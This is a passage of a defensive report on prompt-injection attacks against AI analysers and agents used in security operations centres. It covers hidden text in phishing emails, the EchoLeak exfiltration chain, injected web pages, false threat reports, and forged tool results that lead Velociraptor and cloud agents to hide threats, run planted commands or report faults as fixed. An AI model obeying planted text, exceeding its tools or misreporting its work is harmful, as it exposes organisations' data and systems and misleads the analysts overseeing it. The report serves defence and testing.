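The table adds the remaining controlled results. The first two rows come from a separate test with 20 programs and the same two models.

| Failure | Without the control | With the control | Legitimate cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data taken as authority | The model proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, or 15 of 40 when the prompt marked the file's contents as data | The software authorised none | 40 of 40 requests from the analyst |
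| Repeated data, same location | 23 of 40 false findings validated | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 true findings |
| Repeated data, three tools | 32 of 32 false findings validated | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 true findings |
| Stored guesses taken as fact | No model tried to promote a stored guess without new evidence | Not tested by any such attempt | Not applicable |

In the first row, marking the file's contents as data more than halved the unsafe proposals, and a permission check outside the model stopped the rest. The figure of 35 in 40 is not a reliable forecast, because in the later test with real analysis tools, neither model proposed the unsafe action in any of the 32 sessions, even though the planted text reached the models in all of them.

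A broader study in the same paper used four models, 30 programs and 11,520 calls. Without protection, the misleading content raised the rate of the targeted error by only about 4 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. Together, these results show that the failure can be severe in some set-ups, but not that it is common.

Stored guesses have been tested least. When the models wrote notes for later use, 8 of 16 drafts marked a claim as validated, and the check on findings downgraded all eight claims to hypotheses before they were saved. When the models read the notes back without new evidence, no output marked a hypothesis as validated. The experiment therefore shows that software can keep a claim labelled as a hypothesis, but not that the label would stop a determined attack.

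Zeltser (2026), in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, recommends the simpler precaution of hiding earlier reports from the agent because it may reuse their conclusions. This suits a fresh analysis of a single file but is harder to follow in a long investigation, where forgetting earlier work would waste a lot of time. In that case, each note should at least include its status and the evidence behind it.

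### Agreement between tools

Some designs depend on tools checking one another. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system for analysing Mac malware in which four agents, each with a different analysis tool, work in sequence. Each agent must verify or reject the previous agents' claims, and a second round reviews the results of the first.

This caught several errors. One tool had garbled the address of the attackers' server, and another had produced a "download" command that the malware did not contain. The design works well against such errors because different tools tend to make different mistakes.

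SentinelOne calls the four tools independent analysts. That is fair for parsing mistakes but not for text planted by the file's author, because all four tools would read that text correctly and report it. A sceptical agent might still notice that no working code uses the planted string, but SentinelOne does not report a test with planted text.

The design also departs from Zeltser's advice, since each agent receives the earlier findings. This helped in one test, where only the Ghidra agent initially found some disguised strings and the others confirmed them when asked directly. As a compromise, each agent could examine the file before it reads the others' conclusions, though that would cost more.

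### Agents that describe the wrong program

Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, tried to make an agent describe a different program from the one it was analysing. The agent used Ghidra and a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers wrote four short, harmless programs containing hostile text, and the agent misdescribed all four. One only printed a greeting, but the agent reported that it printed Fibonacci numbers.

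The same four files also misled a much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, although the researchers had used only Qwen to develop the text. The larger model listed the greeting among the program's strings but left it out of its conclusion. For another file, it explained the real program's text as a leftover from older code. An analyst who reads only the conclusion would miss this evidence, so a useful report includes any evidence that does not fit the conclusion.

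Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that results from four toy programs are weak evidence about complex malware. They also expect that a person reading the code would easily notice the long, unnecessary block of text, so the attack is most dangerous where no person reads the code.

In a follow-up, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tested whether a filter could catch the text before the model read it. They made 20 programs and tried two detectors, the first of which searched for a fixed pattern. After a small change to the formatting, that detector caught none of the 20 files, and the attack still worked on 8 of them with Qwen and on 10 with GPT-OSS.

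The second detector, a trained classifier, caught all 20 files when it read a list of their strings, but only 15 of 24 functions when it read the decompiled code. Attacks adapted to the classifier both evaded it and misled the agent in all 20 programs when the classifier checked the string lists, and in 13 of 20 when it checked the decompiled code.

The adapted attacks are a demanding test because the researchers could use the classifier's scores to improve their text, which a real attacker may not be able to do. But the gap between 20 of 20 and 15 of 24 appeared before any adaptation. A detector's result on one kind of tool output does not carry over to another, so the detector should scan every output that the model will read.

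Trusting whatever the tools return seems to be a wider weakness. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions and listed "over-trust in observations" among four causes of failure. Attempts to exploit such weaknesses can also make a file easier to detect. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* reports that an open-source tool for defeating AI analysis slowed the analysis but did not stop it, and that defenders can use the tool's traps as signatures to detect files that contain them.

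### Does it help to score the model's claims by rule?

If a model can accept a cover story, a team might prefer not to let it give the verdict. The model could instead list what the program appears to do, and ordinary software could calculate a score from that list. Choi, who also led the ALIBI study, tested this idea in *MARS* (2026).

The test used six models and 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them harmless. Each model received the same evidence twice. Once it chose a label directly, and once it listed claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, which a fixed formula turned into a label. The direct labels were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

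This is consistent with the results on corroboration. Choi's formula scores the category and severity of a claim but doesn't check where the evidence came from. It also subtracts points for signs that a program is harmless, so an attacker could lower the score by planting them. Santos-Grueiro's control checks whether a particular finding has enough separate support, not whether the whole file is malicious. A SOC could take the label directly from the model and still check the provenance of each finding before it enters the report.

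Choi also altered the stored evidence for 182 files and tested three of the models again. With web addresses and similar indicators removed, the share of malicious files that raised an alert fell by 29 percentage points with scored claims, but by only 10 with direct labels. Adding harmless-looking material lowered the share by about 4 points with direct labels and had no clear effect with scored claims.

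Text that resembled instructions had no clear effect on average, but the effect differed greatly between models. When a formula scored the models' claims to produce a verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, while GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 of its files. Some of Gemini's losses may be due to chance, because its scored verdicts also varied when Choi repeated the same analysis. Even so, the formula did not protect against bad claims from the model.

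Storing the model's claims lets a team that discovers an attack change its scoring rules and apply the new rules to old cases without calling the model again. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

In the same study, every model failed to analyse eleven malicious files, although nobody had designed those files to attack the analyser. The failures occurred because the software limited the number of strings it collected but not their length. Some strings ran to millions of characters, and the evidence for a single file reached 25.2 MB. A limit on the total size would prevent the failure, as long as the software records that it cut the evidence.

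### From static tests to working products

Most of these experiments gave the model only static evidence, but products may provide more. CrowdStrike says its malware analysis agent also runs each file in a sandbox, compares it with similar samples and checks it against more than 5,000 detection rules. A cover story cannot change what the program does in a sandbox, and Choi and colleagues say they did not design theirs to defeat one. The story might still affect how the model interprets the sandbox's record of the program's behaviour, since the model reads the story and the record together.

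It is uncertain how much a sandbox record helps. In the MARS study, Choi added one to the evidence for each of 20 selected files. The test used no planted text. With single-pass scoring, alerts on malicious Windows programs rose from five of seven to all seven, but alerts on malicious Linux programs fell from six of seven to five. A sandbox also records only what a program does during the test, which lasted 60 seconds here.

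Good accuracy on ordinary malware is weak evidence that a model understands what it reads. In the MARS study, a classifier that used only five properties of each file, such as its size and whether it was signed, averaged 93.6% across harmless and malicious Windows programs. The six models averaged slightly less, 92.4%, with direct labels. A vendor could therefore report a high score on a similar collection even if its model relies mostly on superficial clues.

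Newer models have replaced several of those tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the most alarming result. Canale tested the newer Gemini 4 on alerts, not files, so that test does not show how often a malicious program could mislead it. A SOC can measure this for its own analyser in an isolated laboratory by adding a cover story to malware the analyser already detects and comparing the verdicts before and after. The test should also include legitimate security tools, because a model that calls every such tool malicious would still flag the altered malware.

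## What are the risks in emails, web pages and outside reports?

When an attacker plants a false explanation in malware, the model can compare it with the code, which contradicts it. Emails, web pages and outside reports are mostly prose, and the attacker may have written all of it, so the model has less to check a claim against.

The evidence is stronger for some attacks through these channels than for others. A team should label each threat as documented if attackers have used it on real targets, demonstrated if only researchers have made it work, or plausible if nobody has shown it working but the system's design would allow it.

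| Channel | Who can write to it | What the model may read that a person misses | Attacks to model first | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows an address | Hidden text, invisible characters, full headers | Hide an attack | Documented attempts |
| Fetched web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post on it or break into it | Comments, metadata, invisible page elements | Hide an attack; leak data | Documented evasion of analysis tools; demonstrated injection |
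| Threat intelligence | The publisher, and anyone whose claims it repeats | Passages cut off from the page that showed their source | Plant false information; misdirect | Demonstrated in small experiments |
| Outside submissions | The reporter, and whoever wrote the enclosed evidence | Hidden text in enclosed emails and documents | Hide an attack; deny analysis | Documented in other screening tools; plausible for a SOC |

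### What an email contains besides its message

Many emails carry their message twice, once as plain text and once in HTML, the language of web pages, but the mail program shows only one version. HTML can also contain comments that aren't displayed and text that is too small or pale to read. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda often found instructions hidden in these ways, in base64 and in zero-width characters.

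ReversingLabs describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which a summariser received 1,009 characters of an email while the reader saw 537. A team can measure this gap by rendering each email as an image, extracting the visible words and comparing them with the text in the prompt. Legitimate newsletters also hide some text, so a gap is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that an email is malicious.

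An email's headers mix the sender's claims with the receiving server's findings. One email that Barracuda examined had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score. Since a sender can write headers that imitate the results of a security check, the software should pass on only the results that the company's own mail gateway added.

The same email had a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message, so the victim could open it but many scanners could not. An analyser should record such an attachment as "unreadable", as it would a malware file it failed to parse. VMRay's *A brief overview of phishing evolution* points out that one phishing email is rarely just one sample, because each link or attachment leads to more material. A "benign" verdict on the message alone is therefore not enough to close the case.

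Images can contain the whole message, where a text search can't find it. QR codes hide links from simple filters, and an employee who scans one with a phone leaves the company's protected network. Barracuda lists documents containing QR codes among the stealthier delivery methods in its 2026 report on email threats. Ordinary software can decode these codes and check the address like any other link. A QR code can also hold a sentence, so an attacker could use one to send a message to a model, but that threat is only plausible.

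Visible text needs checking too, especially the quoted conversation under a message, which the sender can invent. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails with made-up threads between a chief executive and a supplier. That campaign targeted people, but *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the same trick can mislead a model. Software can search the company's mail archive for the earlier messages and add the result to the model's input.

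### What phishers have tried

Phishing emails have carried text apparently meant for AI filters since at least August 2025. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a fake password warning whose plain-text version contained instructions to reason in repeated loops and give at least ten different perspectives. A model that complied might run out of time or room, which would be denial of analysis. The researcher who found the email was not certain of the text's purpose and thought it might be noise or a false flag.

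SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice emailed on 6 September 2025. The email contained hidden text, written as a finished assessment, that rated it low risk. Its attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a file containing more text meant for language models.

The most common trick is to hide harmless, unrelated text in the email. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, found this more often than overt commands, which appeared in less than 1% of the cases they saw. One cloud-storage scam contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and a health-insurance lure contained a scene from a romance novel. A detector looking for commands or claims about the email would miss this text because it contains neither. If the trick works at all,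 it works by making more of the email look ordinary.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." Sublime's product caught both published examples, though Sublime could not have reported emails that it missed.

Some attackers use forged structure. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a credential-phishing email with a block of fake browser data below a large blank space. The block was written in the first person, like the model's own notes, and included a promise to ignore embedded instructions. Sublime flagged this email as well.

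In October 2026, Sublime found invoice fraud aimed at agents that summarise or act on email. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, says the invoices were for around $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. The attackers wrote the instructions in Unicode tag characters, an obsolete set that most programs do not display but a model may be able to read.

Attackers sometimes use invisible characters to get past filters rather than to give a model instructions. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for these characters and found a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million emails a day. The messages it sampled contained no instructions. The attackers had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words, but more than 99% of the emails triggered other defences.

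The first version of the detector also flagged emails containing the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis use the same characters. Software should therefore decode the characters and record whether they spell out a message. Microsoft recommends removing the characters before either a filter or a model reads the email. A SOC should also keep the original email.

### How much does planted text affect email detectors?

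In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) started with emails that three models had all correctly identified as phishing. They had GPT-4o rewrite the emails in polished business language, which left 189 usable emails, and then added each of six short planted texts. These included a direct command, a claim of authority and a claim that security systems had verified the sender.

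| Model | Rewritten emails missed | Rewritten emails with planted text missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% (8 of 189) | 1.1% (13 of 1,134) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% (24 of 189) | 2.9% (33 of 1,134) |
| Grok-3 | 0% (0 of 189) | 1.6% (18 of 1,134) |

The planted text made the phishing easier for two of the three models to catch. Hasan and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, but the likely reason is that a sentence addressed to a classifier looks suspicious. Good grammar helped the attacker more than any of the planted commands did.

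In a separate test, the researchers added one command to 1,000 phishing emails, and the models missed between 1.3% and 12.3% of them. Those figures include any emails the models would have missed without the command. Grok-3 had the highest rate, but it was only 88% accurate on ordinary emails, so the command may have made little difference to its result.

The planted texts were each a sentence or two, and none gave a detailed innocent explanation. The low rates therefore don't show that a model would resist a detailed cover story, which was the most effective kind of text in alerts and malware.

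### EchoLeak: how one email exposed internal data

An attacker may also want the model to reveal information. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how data moved through the system.

1. An outsider emailed an employee. The hostile text read like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
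2. The employee later asked Copilot about internal work. Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with confidential material and put both in one prompt.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer, and did not mention the email.
4. A filter should have removed outside links from the answer, but it did not recognise the format of this one.
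5. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule allowed requests only to approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
6. The Teams service contacted the attacker's server, and the address it requested contained the confidential details.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025.

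Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. Here "real-world" means that the flaw was in a real product, since Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect inbox data and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

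This attack is easier to start through a security mailbox, because a triage analyser reads every reported email, usually soon after it arrives. Copilot read the hostile email only if an employee's question retrieved it.

How much an attacker can steal through an email depends on what else is in the prompt. An analyser that receives one email and nothing else has little to leak. If the software adds past incidents or employee records, the prompt also contains material worth stealing. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents, which for an assistant means ignoring some relevant information. A SOC can do this and lose less useful information by having the model judge the email alone, then using ordinary software to look up the affected employee.

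A console that shows plain text and loads no images would have stopped this version of the leak, because the data would have had no way out. A list of approved sites is weaker protection unless the team has checked that none of them forwards requests elsewhere. Because the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, the software should list beside the answer everything that entered the prompt, without relying on the model to cite its sources.

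### Web pages fetched during an investigation

An analyst checking where a phishing link leads may have software fetch the page and give it to a model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, measured how well planted text could mislead such a model. They built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and planted one of 25 texts in one of eight places on each page, making 2,000 pages in all. Each model received the page's HTML, a screenshot and the web address. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave any answer other than "phishing", including a refusal or output that the software could not read.

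The researchers compared a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and a defence called InjectDefuser. The defence marks the page as untrusted, splits the web address into its parts, supplies the brand's real domains and checks the format of the answer.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | InjectDefuser, real phishing pages | Harmless sites flagged by InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
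| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 25.2% |

With the simple prompt, the most successful text was a cover story that presented the page as research or security training. It worked 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. A fake page's domain contradicts this story, though the page has no working code that would. Supplying the brand's real domains is therefore a sensible defence, although somebody has to keep the list current.

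GPT-5's 0.3% is the study's most favourable result. On 25 real phishing sites in which the researchers had planted text, the rate was 8.9%. The two tests used different mixtures of text, so realism doesn't explain the whole gap, but a SOC would do better to plan around the higher figure. The defence also led Gemma 3 to call a quarter of harmless sites phishing.

Attack text placed in the HTML where visitors don't see it generally worked better than text in the image. Koide and colleagues found that more capable models were better at reading faint text in images, which can make them more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Phrases in the web address alone succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5 with the simple prompt and an unchanged page.

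trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* relays a Google finding that malicious injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase says nothing about how common they were to start with.

An attacker can hide a phishing page from the model by showing it a different page. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that phishing pages collect a visitor's screen size, language, region and browser plugins. If these suggest an analysis tool, the page shows an error or redirects to another site. The model may then correctly describe a harmless page that no victim would see. Software should save the full chain of redirects, repeat the visit with an ordinary browser setup, and treat an error page as a failed analysis.

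Opening a link also gives the attacker information. The link in Scholten and Filar's example contained the target's email address in encoded form, so whoever ran the site could learn when that person's copy was opened and from which network. Personalised links are documented, and an attacker could plausibly notice a SOC's visit and take the page down. The SOC can hide its identity by fetching the page from a network with no visible connection to the company, but the link still identifies the recipient. If the SOC removes the identifying part, the page may not load. The SOC should decide in advance which links its software may open.

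Links that the model composes can also carry private data out. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to search an inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the targeted company's endpoint records might not show it. A tool that fetches links should accept only addresses that ordinary software, rather than the model, has copied from the evidence.

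### False threat intelligence

SOCs collect reports about attackers from vendors, blogs and shared feeds. They extract indicators, such as the domains, network addresses and files associated with an attack, and often block them. A person reading a report on a website can judge its publisher, but a model may receive only a few paragraphs from a search, with the source reduced to a line of metadata or missing.

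Even an accurate report can cause harm if a model drops its warnings. In its report on the invisible characters, Microsoft says about 92% of the campaign's emails came from one block of network addresses. The block belongs to ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that the attackers were abusing, and Microsoft warns that it is "not an IOC on its own" (indicator of compromise). A model that extracted the addresses without the warning could lead a SOC to block mail from many honest companies. An attacker could aim for the same result by publishing a false report that lists a service the victim depends on.

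Attribution has a similar weakness. Reports often mention several groups, for instance because another group once used the same method. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models confuse this background with the subject of the report. This confusion would make it easier for an attacker to shift the blame to somebody else.

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to counter false reports by scoring their sources. A model compares pairs of documents, and the later one counts as citing the earlier one if it continues its discussion. The system then applies PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, so a document gains authority when authoritative documents cite it. The score falls as the document ages and rises with its authors' track record. When an analyst asks a question, the search finds twice as many passages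 as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

The researchers tested this by planting false documents, including one that linked Cozy Bear, a Russian group, to China, and then asking the system five questions about known groups. The system answered four correctly. For those four, the best true source scored at least 0.85 out of 1, and the planted ones at most 0.33. For the other question, the search found only planted documents, and the system gave no answer.

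Five questions about famous groups are an easy test, because plenty of true material exists. A new threat may have only one or two reports, so a false report would have few true ones to compete with. Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who did know could publish several documents that support each other.

Even experienced readers may not recognise a false report by its style. Jia and colleagues cite research in which people could not tell generated threat reports from real ones, whatever their background. Checking what a block would do is more dependable. Before blocking an indicator, software can compare it with a list of services the company uses and measure how much normal traffic the block would stop. If the indicator is new and comes from an unfamiliar source, the software can raise alerts on it for a few days before blocking anything.

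### Reports from outsiders

A SOC may also accept bug reports, abuse complaints and suspicious emails that employees forward. As with tickets, the sender may not have written the evidence in the message. When an employee forwards a phishing email, the software should keep the employee's note separate from the phishing email in the prompt. It also should not assume that an employee sent a message to the reporting address just because the message names one.

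Mascellino's list of Barracuda's real-world examples includes a CV with a hidden line for the screening model, a close precedent for planted instructions in these inputs. An attacker could plant similar instructions in a bug report to get a high severity rating, or in an abuse complaint to make the model recommend suspending an innocent customer. If the analyser can run the steps in a bug report, an attacker could also use the report to run commands, a risk that belongs with those of agents.

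Large numbers of plausible reports can cause problems even if none contains planted text. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Google had suspended its open-source bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports of flaws, because of AI-generated vulnerability reports. An attacker could send such reports deliberately to bury a genuine one or keep analysts busy during an intrusion, and a language model would make this take little effort.

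When few reports are genuine, a model that sorts the queue helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 500 reports arrive and five describe real flaws. A model that recognises four of the five and wrongly passes 10% of the others sends analysts about 54 reports, of which about 50 are false. Hasan and colleagues measured a similar effect with 200 emails, 20 of them phishing. Depending on the model and prompt, 34% to 84% of the flagged emails were phishing.

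Reports in some languages can cause more false alarms, which add to a team's work. In one test on mostly legitimate emails, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones in English, but an average of 24.1% when they were translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. A team that receives reports in several languages should measure its false alarm rate in each.

A team that rejected every report that seemed to come from an AI would also reject real findings. It can instead ask for evidence that is hard to fake and easy to check, such as a test case that crashes the named version of a program in an isolated environment. It can also group duplicates and limit how many open reports a new sender may have. During a flood of reports, somebody should read a random sample of those the model ranked lowest.

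## What changes when the model can run tools or take action?

When an analyser wrongly labels a phishing email "benign", the harm comes once a person or program relies on the label, and an analyst may still catch the mistake. An agent with response tools can cause harm directly by disconnecting a computer, blocking an address or resetting a password, and the error may go unnoticed until, for example, a shop can't take payments.

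The harm from a wrong action depends mostly on its target. Isolating an intern's laptop and isolating the payment server may take the same tool call with a different machine name. A hijacked agent can also be harder to spot than an ordinary intruder because it works from an approved account. According to SC Media, Tenet, the startup that planted text in firewall logs, warns that endpoint defences treat an agent's actions as authorised.

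Vendors already sell agents with such powers. OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* describes SOC agents that can rewrite firewall rules, but reports that attackers had not yet exploited them at scale, so most of the evidence on security agents comes from researchers' tests.

### Why investigation tools are so powerful

An investigator may need to read the memory or locked system files of any computer that an intruder has accessed. Forensic software therefore runs with high privileges on every machine, and a central server controls it. Velociraptor's developers call their product a "highly privileged service" with access to thousands of computers. Some of its built-in tasks run any command the user supplies. An agent that logs in to the server as an administrator gets all these abilities, even if its only job is to list suspicious programs.

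An agent's evidence comes from computers that the attacker may control. Velociraptor's developers warn that a compromised computer can omit evidence, invent results, raise false alerts or report that a collection has finished before it has collected anything. Human investigators face the same problem, but an agent may take an empty result as a sign that the computer is clean and move on to its next step within seconds.

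A compromised computer can also report a false hostname, so a tool that isolates computers should identify them by their Velociraptor client ID. Velociraptor derives this ID from a cryptographic key, which prevents a compromised computer from faking another machine's ID.

### A forensic agent turned against its own network

At the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Nakajima showed what could happen when a language model runs Velociraptor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The simulated attacker had broken into one Windows computer on a network that also contained Linux machines.

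In the first scenario, the attacker planted text in the settings of a scheduled task, which is a program that Windows starts at set times. In the second, the text was in a web server's reply and reached the agent only when it looked up a suspicious connection. Both texts faked the structure that marks the end of a tool's result, then added an order with false authority. MCP returns results in JSON, a format that marks where each value begins and ends, and many people had expected this to keep data separate from instructions.

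Nakajima demonstrated three attacks. In "hide", the agent reported that it had found no threat. In "mislead", it called Microsoft Edge's genuine update task malicious and made up reasons. In "exploit", it used Velociraptor's own functions to run the attacker's program with high privileges, spread to a Linux machine and send data to an outside server.

The exploit attacks worked in stages. The first text suggested a step that an investigator might reasonably take, and the result of that step contained the harmful request. A detector has to check every result the agent receives, because the first record may contain nothing worse than a suggestion to open a file.

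Nakajima measured success rates only for the hide attack, testing four models on four versions of an analyst's request. Each combination had 50 trials, for a total of 800.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON answer | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
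| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The strict request worked far better than the others, but its format may not be the only reason. The request also set out the review steps, listed warning signs, and included a sample answer showing a suspicious task. If these additions made the model lean towards answering "suspicious", it would resist the attack but might also raise more false alarms, which the test did not count. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, adding a fixed format sometimes made the model easier to mislead. Even zero successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

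The looser requests resemble what a busy analyst might type, and the results they produce follow no simple pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash left the evidence out of a third of the brief reviews but never left it out when asked the casual question. Since a SOC can't expect its staff to guess which wording is safe, it can give them saved requests with a required answer format and test those requests.

### What a restricted role does and doesn't stop

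Nakajima's attacks assumed that the agent had administrator access. Velociraptor has a more limited "investigator" role, which Nakajima found sufficient for most forensic work. This role blocked the exploit attacks because it doesn't allow tasks that run arbitrary commands or act on the server itself. It didn't stop the hiding and misleading attacks, which only require the agent to read the planted text and write a false report.

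The investigator role is also weaker than that result suggests. Velociraptor's *Artifact Security* says an investigator still has "many escalation paths" to take over a computer, such as copying memory or files that hold passwords. It describes the restrictions as a best effort against accidents and advises administrators not to give the role to anyone they distrust. An agent that reads an attacker's text is hard to trust. The role stopped the exploits in the demonstration, but a team should still list what else it permits.

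Administrators can go further by fixing a tool's arguments in advance. Velociraptor's example is a task that runs one harmless command to show a computer's network settings. The user can start the task but cannot enter a different command, so hostile text cannot change what it runs. This method takes care, because marking a task as "basic" makes it available to every account allowed to run basic tasks, and the server skips the task's other permission checks for those accounts.

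Role names are a poor guide to permissions, so a threat model that records only "investigator" would hide differences between products. The Investigator role in Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR can run queries and view forensic data but can't isolate computers or run scripts. Velociraptor's investigator role can start collections across many machines at once.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (April 2026) measured how often agents run commands that they find in logs. Its agents diagnose faults in Amazon's cloud, which is similar to a SOC agent's job. The benchmark has 32 attack texts, mostly written to look like repair advice, and ten harmless records. Eight models read each text five times under each of three instructions. The first allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the second added that it must not execute fixes, and the third told it to execute any fix directly.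 The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

The table gives results for the first instruction, except in the last column. "Dangerous" commands include those that change permissions, open a connection for an attacker or delete data.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
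|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

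Telling the agent not to execute fixes was very effective for seven of the eight models. The instruction has no downside and belongs in any agent whose job is only to report. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, though, so the instruction can't replace removing the tool.

The first two columns differ because a model could run a harmful command other than the one planted in the log. Devstral copied the planted command in 15.6% of trials but ran something dangerous in 57.5%. A test that searches only for the attacker's exact words would miss most of those failures.

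The two Claude models flagged most of the attacks but still ran some dangerous commands. *LogJack* concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. The totals don't prove this, because Sonnet missed the attack in 45 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31, and all 31 could be among the 45. One response from Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearer evidence. The model called a command suspicious and removed the outside address that would have received stolen data, but it ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

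That behaviour makes some sense if the agent's main task is to fix a fault, because the log still describes a fault and a cleaned-up version of the attacker's command looks like a repair. Nothing in the test software restricted the model's tools when the model became suspicious. A SOC can use ordinary software to suspend every tool that changes something once the model or a detector flags the evidence.

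The harmless logs help to separate the effect of attacks from a model's over-eagerness. Some were reports of finished incidents that listed the repairs engineers had already made, to test whether a model would repeat them. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on attack logs (15.6%), but the difference could be chance. It copied the attacker's command in some trials, but much of its risk would remain without an attacker. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the hostile text probably caused its 19.4% rate on attack logs, even though Sonnet did not copy the commands from the attacker. These figures are approximate because software identified "dangerous" commands by matching patterns that nobody had validated.

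Of the commercial filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results, which a buyer could easily miss. Checking the agent's proposed commands worked somewhat better, because a command that changes permissions is recognisable even when the log around it looks innocent.

### Why one model can score both 0% and 90%

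Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in *LogJack*'s 160 attack trials. In August 2026, however, Tenet attacked Claude Code, a coding agent running the same model, and succeeded nine times out of ten, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. The agent read Cloudflare's record of a blocked request, changed the company's DNS settings to point to the attacker's domain and reported the problem as resolved.

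The tests differ in their tools, instructions and hostile text, so no single cause explains the gap. Persistence probably matters, because *LogJack* used a fixed set of texts, whereas Tenet also had one AI agent refine an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a published rate of zero can be far too low for a different product.

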